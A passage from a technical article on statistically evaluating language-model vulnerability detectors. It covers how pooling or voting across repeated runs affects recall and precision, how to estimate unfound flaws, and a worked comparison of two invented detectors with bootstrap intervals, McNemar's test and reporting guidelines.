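Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and each run of a detector independently has a 60% chance of flagging each vulnerable function and a 10% chance of flagging each safe one. One run gives about 60 real alarms and 90 false ones, a precision of 40%. Accepting every function flagged in at least one of five runs gives about 99 real alarms and 369 false ones, which lowers precision to 21%. Accepting only those flagged in at least three of the five gives about 68 real alarms and 8 false ones, which raises precision to 90%.

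Voting looks much better here because every verdict in the example is more likely to be right than wrong. A vote favours the answer the detector usually gives, whether or not it is correct. If a vulnerable function has a q of 40%, a vote of five runs reduces its chance of detection to 32%. If a safe function has a q of 60%, the same vote increases its chance of a false alarm to 68%. Voting would not remove the false SQL injection that appeared in 25 of 25 runs, and a vote of five runs would detect Heelan's kernel flaw, with a q of about 8%, less than 1% of the time.

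### Why more runs find less than the formula predicts

The pooling formula requires the detection probability of each sample, but evaluators often know only the average. In the previous section's recall example, the detector averaged 60% because it always found half of the vulnerable functions, never found 30%, and found the remaining 20% half the time. With 60% as the input, the formula predicts 99% recall after five runs. Actual recall would be 69%, and more runs could not raise it above 70%.

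HoF-Bench shows the same shortfall. Across all models, four runs found 53% of the CVEs, which implies about 36% for a single run. If every CVE had a 36% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found 83%.

The beta-binomial model describes this kind of variation. An ordinary binomial model gives a sample one fixed detection probability and treats runs as independent. The beta-binomial model first draws the sample's detection probability, q, from a beta distribution between 0 and 1 with mean p and concentration κ, then uses the same q for every run. A large κ keeps q close to p, while a small κ makes q likely to be near 0 or 1.

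```
q is drawn from Beta(κp, κ(1 − p))

correlation between two runs = 1 / (κ + 1)

chance of a miss in all k runs =
    κ(1 − p)/κ × (κ(1 − p) + 1)/(κ + 1) × ... × (κ(1 − p) + k − 1)/(κ + k − 1)
```

The runs are correlated because they share the same q. If the first run misses a flaw, that is evidence of a low q, so the second run is more likely to miss it too. In HoF-Bench, p depends on the strength of the model and the difficulty of the CVE, and the draw of q allows for a model that is unexpectedly good or bad at one flaw. The beta-binomial version fitted the HoF-Bench results clearly better than the binomial one. The paper's supplement describes a small κ as meaning that runs agree less than independent coin tosses would, but they actually agree more.

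*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports a similar pattern outside security, on a mathematics contest and a test of tool-using agents. The agents' rankings barely changed under the better statistical model, but the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty of the scores.

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper by three of the AISLE researchers for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, estimates κ at about 6.8. That value gives a correlation of 0.13 between runs. The next table shows how even this small correlation affects the detection of a flaw with an average detection probability of 30%.

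| Runs pooled | Found, if runs are independent | Found, with κ = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% |

Reaching a 95% chance of finding the flaw would take 9 independent runs but 18 runs with this correlation.

*Silent Failures* tested 50 models ten times on each of 50 CVEs. The strongest model found an average of 26.7 CVEs per run. Repeating its scans enough to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more cost $41, while a mix of cheap models reached the same target for under $1. These figures exclude the cost of reviewing what the scans report. The researchers also deliberately chose CVEs that models sometimes found and sometimes missed, which excludes flaws where repetition is useless because every run finds them or none does.

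A detector can also lose flaws before they reach the model. Wu and colleagues scanned a version of Pillow ten times that contained 21 vulnerabilities made public later. Only five reached the model, because the system's rules and filters had dropped the other 16. The ten runs together reported four of the five, and a typical run reported one. More runs could have found at most one more of the 21.

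### When different models find different flaws

Using several models can work better than rerunning one, because a second model may be likely to detect flaws that the first usually misses. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a comparison that the security company Echo published in November 2026. Echo scanned three widely used open-source projects with Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and other invalid reports. Of these 121 issues, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by only one.

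Biologists have a method for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and it also works for lists of flaws. If surveyors see many species once and few twice, there are probably many more that they have not seen at all. One version, known as Chao2, uses the number of surveys m:

```
estimated total = found + (m − 1)/m × (found once)² / (2 × found twice)
                = 121 + 2/3 × 100² / 40
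                ≈ 290
```

By this estimate, the three models together found fewer than half of the issues that such scans could report. The estimate is rough because it treats three different models as interchangeable surveys and because Echo has not confirmed all 121 issues. Echo sent 55 findings rated High or Critical to automated attack tests, which confirmed 31 at high severity. Wu and colleagues applied the same method to their ten Pillow runs, which together found 243 places, and estimated that their system could report about 302.

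Mitchell's report does not show how much two scans by the same model would have overlapped, so some of the disagreement may come from chance variation between runs rather than differences between the models. The same caution applies to a test by the security company SRLabs, in which only two of 53 categories of flaw were common to all four models. One of those models also scanned only one of the two code collections, which limited the possible overlap.

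Running one model repeatedly can also make a second model almost redundant. In the Pillow experiment, ten runs of the small model GPT-5 mini covered 97% to 99% of what each of three stronger OpenAI models found in one run. A run cost about $161 with GPT-5 mini and $900 with GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues gave every model the same list of places to judge, which probably explains the overlap, since models that choose where to look can differ in more ways.

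AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that when everyone uses the same few models, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same flaws. In AISLE's benchmark, however, one run finds about two-thirds of what four runs find, which suggests that even two people using the same model and prompt would find only some of the same flaws.

### Measures for each aim

Someone looking for new flaws needs to know what share of them a detector finds at least once in k runs, and how many findings a reviewer must read to get them. Someone who plans to scan once needs the average recall of a single run. A team that takes a flaw's absence from a scan as a sign that it was fixed needs the share of flaws found in all k runs. The share found at least once rises with k and the share found every time falls, so neither can be interpreted without knowing k.

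The three measures can rank the same detectors differently. The next table shows recalculated results from *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, the earlier test of 20 WordPress cases in three runs. Some entries are ranges because the published totals fit more than one set of counts.

| Model | Average of one run | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
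| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75–80% | 50–55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 50% | 45% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 60–65% | 35–40% |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 47% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 55–70% | 5–20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 55–65% | 5–15% |

Gemini and MiniMax have the same average, but MiniMax does better when runs are pooled, and Gemini is more repeatable. Qwen 3.5 has the lowest average but found the flaw in more cases than Gemini over three runs. The researchers did not check most of the 1,600 other findings, so the table does not show how many false alarms came with each extra discovery.

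Agreement between runs needs a separate measure. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of samples on which two runs give the same result, but it is misleading when flags are rare. Suppose two runs over the same 1,000 samples each flag 50, and 30 of the flagged samples are the same. The runs disagree on only 40 samples, so their raw agreement is 96%. But two programs that each flagged 5% of samples at random would agree on about 90.5%, because both would leave most samples unflagged.

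- **Overlap**, also called the Jaccard index, ignores samples that both runs cleared. It divides the 30 shared flags by the 70 samples flagged in either run, which gives 43%.
- **Cohen's kappa**, which has no connection with the κ above, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

In the ten Pillow runs, the model gave 93.1% of the 8,115 candidates the same verdict every time, but two runs shared only about 102 of their 166 combined findings, an overlap of 61%. High agreement, like a small standard deviation, does not show that the verdicts are right.

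### What would settle the dispute

Neither Snyk VulnBench nor HoF-Bench can show whether pooling runs is worthwhile, because that depends on how recall and false alarms change together. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate in a single run. The first has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in each run, and its false alarms always fall on the same tenth of the safe samples. The second always finds the same 60% of the flaws, but each safe sample has a 10% chance of a false alarm in each run.

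| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector, one run | 60% | 10% |
| First detector, five runs pooled | 99% | 10% |
| First detector, majority of five | 68% | 10% |
| Second detector, five runs pooled | 60% | 41% |
| Second detector, majority of five | 60% | 1% |

A team should pool findings across runs of the first detector, where variation is purely a resource, and vote across runs of the second, where it is purely noise. The team could not tell the two detectors apart from single-run scores alone, and it would miss the second detector's extra false alarms if it measured only recall.

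To settle whether findings that change between runs are a fault or a resource, an evaluator could run a detector several times on vulnerable and safe samples and keep every verdict. The evaluator could then calculate recall and specificity for every possible rule, from "flagged at least once" to "flagged every time", and compare each rule with a single run of a more expensive detector at the same total cost. Cichoń and Dmitruk collected three verdicts per function and scored the majority verdict, but their data could also be used to measure the effect of pooling.

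Two studies have tested combination rules on both kinds of code, though they combined different models rather than repeated runs of the same model. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) varied the share of models that had to agree from 30% to 80%. Stricter rules generally did better on patched code and slightly worse on vulnerable code, as the formulas predict. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combined one model that reads the source code with two that read diagrams of its structure. A majority vote improved accuracy by about 2% over the source-code model alone. Keeping all of the source-code model's alarms and adding those on which the other two agreed improved it by about 5%. Because this second rule can only add alarms, accuracy could rise only if more than half of the added alarms were correct.

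In an open-ended scan, where safe samples are hard to define, the useful measure is the precision of the findings each new run adds. On average, the second run on Pillow added 32 findings and the third added 18. Reviewers in the project-scale study needed 25 minutes per finding. At that rate, checking the additional findings would take about 13 hours for the second run and another 7 or 8 for the third. Wu and colleagues did not test whether those findings were real.

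## A worked evaluation from test set to results table

A software team wants to screen code changes before they go into its product. About 2% of the changes introduce a vulnerability, and people will read every alarm. The team must choose between two detectors, A and B. The team, the detectors and their counts are invented, but the calculations would be the same for real ones. Each sample is one function as it stands after a change.

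### Two test sets for two questions

The simplest test set would be a random sample of past changes, but 1,200 of them would include only about 24 vulnerable ones. If a detector caught 13 of the 24, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 35% to 72%. The team would have to label about 10,000 changes to get 200 vulnerable ones, so it builds two test sets instead:

- **200 pairs**, each a vulnerable function and its fixed version, from past security fixes. They measure recall and the ability to tell flawed code from repaired code.
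- **1,000 ordinary safe functions**, drawn at random from last year's changes. They measure specificity on the code the detector will mostly see.

The team uses only fixes published after both models' training data ends. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found that mixing 20% of the test data into a model's fine-tuning data raised its F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, about as much as the gap the team later finds between A and B.

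The ordinary functions also need checking, because at a prevalence of 2%, about 20 of every 1,000 random changes are vulnerable. Reviewers therefore examine every ordinary function that either detector flags, without knowing which detector flagged it, and replace any that are vulnerable.

### What the team fixes before starting

The team writes down its rules before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the ones that favour a particular detector.

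| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prompt | One for each detector, chosen on 40 other pairs and then left alone |
| Model version | An exact dated version, with the settings the team will use in practice |
| Answer format | An explanation, then a last line with 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe |
| Unreadable answers | Count as "safe", because the screening tool acts only on alarms |
| Runs | Five over all 1,400 functions |
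| Main measures | Recall, and precision at a prevalence of 2% |

Each detector gets its own prompt because models respond differently to the same wording and layout. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The version matters because one product name can cover several models. Evertz and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 on recognizing hateful posts, which is a yes-or-no judgment like vulnerability detection, though it doesn't involve code. One version had a recall of 82% and the other 41%, so a paper that named the model only as "GPT-4" could have reported either figure. Of the 72 papers on language models and security that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, 53 did not identify the model precisely,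 and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

Running two detectors five times each produces 14,000 verdicts. More runs would barely narrow the intervals, and fewer would poorly estimate how often verdicts change between runs.

### How many samples are enough

The Wilson interval shows how precisely a test set of a given size can measure a rate. If a detector is right on a share p of n samples, the 95% interval is:

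```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )        with z = 1.96
```

The z² terms pull the centre slightly towards 50% and keep the interval between 0 and 100%. They matter most when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1.

| Observed rate | Interval with 200 samples | Interval with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
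| 85% | 79.4% to 89.3% | 82.7% to 87.1% |
| 98% | 95.0% to 99.2% | 96.9% to 98.7% |
| 100% | 98.1% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

For recall, 200 samples are adequate, since an error of several points would not change the team's decision much. Specificity needs more, because precision at low prevalence is very sensitive to it. The prevalence formula gives these results for a detector with 60% recall when 2% of functions are vulnerable:

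| Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 71% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 29% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% |

A detector that cleared 98% of 200 safe functions could have a specificity anywhere from 95.0% to 99.2%, which puts its precision between 20% and 61%. With 1,000 safe functions, the precision range narrows to 29–49%. Recall has a much smaller effect. At 98% specificity, raising recall from 55% to 65% would raise precision only from 36% to 40%.

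If a detector raises no false alarms on n safe samples, the rule of three puts its true false positive rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 samples, the limit is 1%. A detector with a rate of exactly 1% would clear all 300 only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The Wilson interval puts the limit slightly higher, at 1.3%, because it allows for error in both directions.

Even if a model raises no false alarms on 300 safe functions, the upper limit on its false positive rate is still 1%. At that rate, with 60% recall and a prevalence of 2%, only 55% of alarms would be real. No false alarms on 1,000 safe functions would lower the limit to 0.3% and raise that precision to 80%.

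### The counts from five runs

Detector A flags a lot of code, and detector B flags much less.

| Detector and run | Vulnerable flagged, of 200 | Fixed flagged, of 200 | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Ordinary safe flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, run 1 | 168 | 121 | 54 | 7 | 117 |
| A, run 2 | 172 | 117 | 60 | 5 | 124 |
| A, run 3 | 170 | 124 | 53 | 7 | 121 |
| A, run 4 | 173 | 118 | 60 | 5 | 116 |
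| A, run 5 | 167 | 120 | 53 | 6 | 122 |
| **A, mean** | **170** | **120** | **56** | **6** | **120** |
| B, run 1 | 108 | 51 | 66 | 9 | 14 |
| B, run 2 | 113 | 49 | 71 | 7 | 16 |
| B, run 3 | 110 | 53 | 66 | 9 | 15 |
| B, run 4 | 106 | 50 | 64 | 8 | 13 |
| B, run 5 | 113 | 47 | 73 | 7 | 17 |
| **B, mean** | **110** | **50** | **68** | **8** | **15** |

All the measures for a run follow from its row. In the first run, they are:

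| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 168 / 200 = 84% | 108 / 200 = 54% |
| Precision on the pairs | 168 / (168 + 121) = 58% | 108 / (108 + 51) = 68% |
| F1 on the pairs | 2 × 168 / (200 + 168 + 121) = 69% | 2 × 108 / (200 + 108 + 51) = 60% |
| Net score | (54 − 7) / 200 = 0.235 | (66 − 9) / 200 = 0.285 |
| Specificity on ordinary code | 883 / 1,000 = 88.3% | 986 / 1,000 = 98.6% |
| Precision at 2% | 0.02 × 0.84 / (0.02 × 0.84 + 0.98 × 0.117) = 13% | 0.02 × 0.54 / (0.02 × 0.54 + 0.98 × 0.014) = 44% |

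The last row is calculated from recall on the pairs and the false positive rate on the ordinary functions. Using the false positive rate on the fixed versions instead would give A a precision of 3%, which is far too low because very few of the functions the team screens resemble recently repaired code.

A's F1 in the five runs is 68.7%, 70.3%, 68.8%, 70.5% and 68.6%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 0.9 points. B's mean is 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Flagging every function would score 66.7%, so a reader who saw only F1 might conclude that B is less useful than flagging everything.

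Model A gave no unreadable answers. Model B gave 35 in 7,000 replies: 20 on vulnerable functions, 5 on fixed versions and 10 on ordinary functions. The team's rule is to count unreadable answers as "safe". Counting them all as alarms instead would raise B's recall from 55% to 57% and lower its precision, when 2% of functions are vulnerable, from 43% to 41%, so the rule makes little difference here.

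### Intervals that allow for the choice of functions

The team uses the bootstrap described earlier, with 10,000 draws, to estimate how the scores would vary with other functions of the same kind. Each draw resamples whole pairs and ordinary functions separately and keeps all five verdicts from both detectors.

This calculation needs the verdict on each function in each run, which the table of totals doesn't show. In this example, A gave the same verdict in all five runs on 180 of the 200 vulnerable functions, and B did so on 166. The bootstrap gives an interval of 67% to 72% for A's F1 and 56% to 66% for B's. The bootstrap standard error for A's F1 is 1.2 points, about three times the 0.4-point standard error of the mean estimated from the variation between runs.

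Precision at 2% has an interval of 11% to 15% for A and 33% to 57% for B. B's interval is wide because it depends on about 15 false alarms per run, and a few more or fewer would change the result noticeably. Testing B on another 1,000 ordinary functions would narrow the interval far more than another five runs.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 tend to be too narrow on small test sets. They tested sets of up to 100 samples, so the problem should be smaller here, but the interval's limits are still approximate. They recommend a Bayesian method that simulates plausible values for the four rates (true and false positives and negatives) and calculates F1 from each simulation. Their simple version treats every sample as independent, so the team would have to adapt it to keep the pairs together.

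### Comparing the detectors on the same functions

Because A and B judged the same functions, the team compares them with a paired bootstrap, which calculates the difference between their scores within each draw. Overlap between the detectors' separate intervals doesn't show that they are equally good.

B's net score is 5 points higher than A's. The paired interval for the difference runs from 2 points in A's favour to 12 in B's. Resampling the detectors separately would have given a wider interval, from 4 points in A's favour to 14 in B's. B scores higher than A in about 92% of the draws. This suggests that B is better at telling flawed functions from their fixes, but doesn't establish it, because the paired interval includes zero.

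The other differences are clearer. A's F1 is 8 points higher, with an interval of 4 to 13. B's specificity on ordinary code is 10.5 points higher, with an interval of 8.7 to 12.3.

### McNemar's test for a single run

A team that could afford only one run could compare the detectors with McNemar's test. It uses only the samples on which one detector is right and the other is wrong, since the rest say nothing about which is better. The first run gives these counts for the 200 pairs:

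| | B correct | B not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 30 | 24 |
| **A not correct** | 36 | 110 |

If the detectors were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of the 60 pairs on which they differ. B won 36 and A won 24. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

```
(36 − 24)² / (36 + 24) = 144 / 60 = 2.4
```

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 12% of the time, so one run doesn't show that B gets more pairs right. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact binomial test, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss, is safer than this formula.

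The same test shows a clear difference in specificity between A and B. In the first run, A alone flagged 105 of the ordinary functions and B alone flagged 2. The statistic is 103² / 107, or about 99. If their specificity were equal, it would almost never exceed 11.

The five runs use the same 200 pairs, so their disagreements shouldn't be added up and put into the same formula. Doing so would give about 300 disagreements, of which B would win 180 and A 120. The statistic would be 60² / 300, or 12, which chance would produce only about once in 2,000 tests. The paired bootstrap, which treats the data as 200 pairs, gives a difference in correct pairs of 6 points in B's favour, with an interval from 1 point in A's favour to 13 in B's.

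### The finished table

Figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs, in percentage points. The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals. A positive difference means A did better. The net score appears as a percentage for easier comparison with the other rows.

| Measure | A | A, interval | B | B, interval | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.0% ± 1.3 | 80% to 89% | 55.0% ± 1.5 | 49% to 61% | +30 (24 to 36) |
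| Fixed versions cleared | 40.0% ± 1.4 | 34% to 46% | 75.0% ± 1.1 | 69% to 81% | −35 (−42 to −28) |
| F1 on the pairs | 69.4% ± 0.9 | 67% to 72% | 61.1% ± 1.4 | 56% to 66% | +8 (4 to 13) |
| Correct pairs | 28.0% ± 1.8 | 22% to 34% | 34.0% ± 1.9 | 28% to 40% | −6 (−13 to 1) |
| Net score | 25.0% ± 2.3 | 19% to 31% | 30.0% ± 2.3 | 23% to 37% | −5 (−12 to 2) |
| Specificity on ordinary code | 88.0% ± 0.3 | 86% to 90% | 98.5% ± 0.2 | 97.8% to 99.2% | −10.5 (−12.3 to −8.7) |
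| Precision at 2% | 12.6% ± 0.4 | 11% to 15% | 42.9% ± 1.9 | 33% to 57% | −30 (−45 to −20) |

A has the higher F1 on the pairs, where half of the functions are vulnerable. When 2% of functions are vulnerable, B has the higher F1, at about 48% compared with about 22% for A.

In 10,000 changes, 200 of them vulnerable, A would catch about 170 flaws and raise 1,176 false alarms, while B would catch 110 and raise 147. If each alarm took 25 minutes to check, the pace in the project-scale study, reviewing A's alarms would take about 560 hours and reviewing B's about 107. Each of the 60 additional flaws A catches would therefore take about seven and a half more hours of review. The team should choose B unless catching one more flaw before release is worth roughly a working day.

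The 2% prevalence is an estimate, so the team also tries other values. B's precision would be 27% at a prevalence of 1% and 60% at 4%, compared with 7% and 23% for A. B has the higher precision at any prevalence because it is about 37 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as an ordinary safe one, while A is 7 times as likely.

Labelling errors could distort the results more. If reviewers had left 20 vulnerable functions among the 1,000 ordinary ones, B would have flagged about 11 of them, all counted as false alarms. Its measured false positive rate would have risen from 1.5% to 2.6%, and its estimated precision would have fallen from 43% to 30%. A's estimated precision would have fallen only from 13% to 11%. The more specific a detector is, the more such errors lower its estimated precision.

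Both detectors would also catch fewer flaws than the table suggests if the flaws in future changes are harder to find than those in past fixes.

### What a report must state

Published results are often hard to check. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 studies from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that seemed complete. The researchers could run only five of the 18. They partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

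One of the two partial successes was a study of vulnerability detection in C and C++ code. Angermeir and colleagues ran its GPT-3.5 experiments 30 times with eight prompt configurations, for about $36, and judged about two-thirds of the original results reproducible. With one configuration, precision ranged from 50% to 82% across runs, while accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%. The original paper reported a precision of 75%, but another run of the same detector could have produced a very different figure.

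Many of the problems were basic omissions. Of the 85 studies, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 left out essential parts. Only 29 reported the temperature, 50 reported the prompts, and eight did not name the model. Some models were no longer available, which better reporting could not have fixed.

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, last revised in June 2026, distinguish between what a paper must report and what it should report. A paper must give the exact model version, settings and date, publish its prompts, and explain why its metrics suit the question. A metric's popularity is not a sufficient reason, which rules out the common defence that F1 is widely used. A paper should also repeat its experiments, justify the number of runs, report the spread of results, and use a suitable statistical test for comparisons. The guidelines cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64% of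 which reported only a single pass.

Following these rules doesn't guarantee that someone else will get the same numbers. Angermeir and colleagues found no feature associated with better reproducibility, not even a fixed model version, although five studies are too few to rule one out. But with complete reporting, a reader can at least recalculate the scores and see why a second attempt produced different results.

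For a vulnerability detector, a report should therefore state:

- the exact model version, settings, dates and full prompt, along with any tools the detector could use
- where the vulnerable and safe samples came from, who checked the labels, and whether the code was public before the model's training ended
- what counts as a correct alarm, and how many answers were unreadable in each class
- the four counts for every run, separately for each test set
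- the number of runs, the reason for it, and what each ± figure means
- an interval that allows for the choice of samples and keeps pairs and projects together
- the prevalence behind every precision and F1 figure
- for a comparison, the difference between detectors on the same samples, with its own interval
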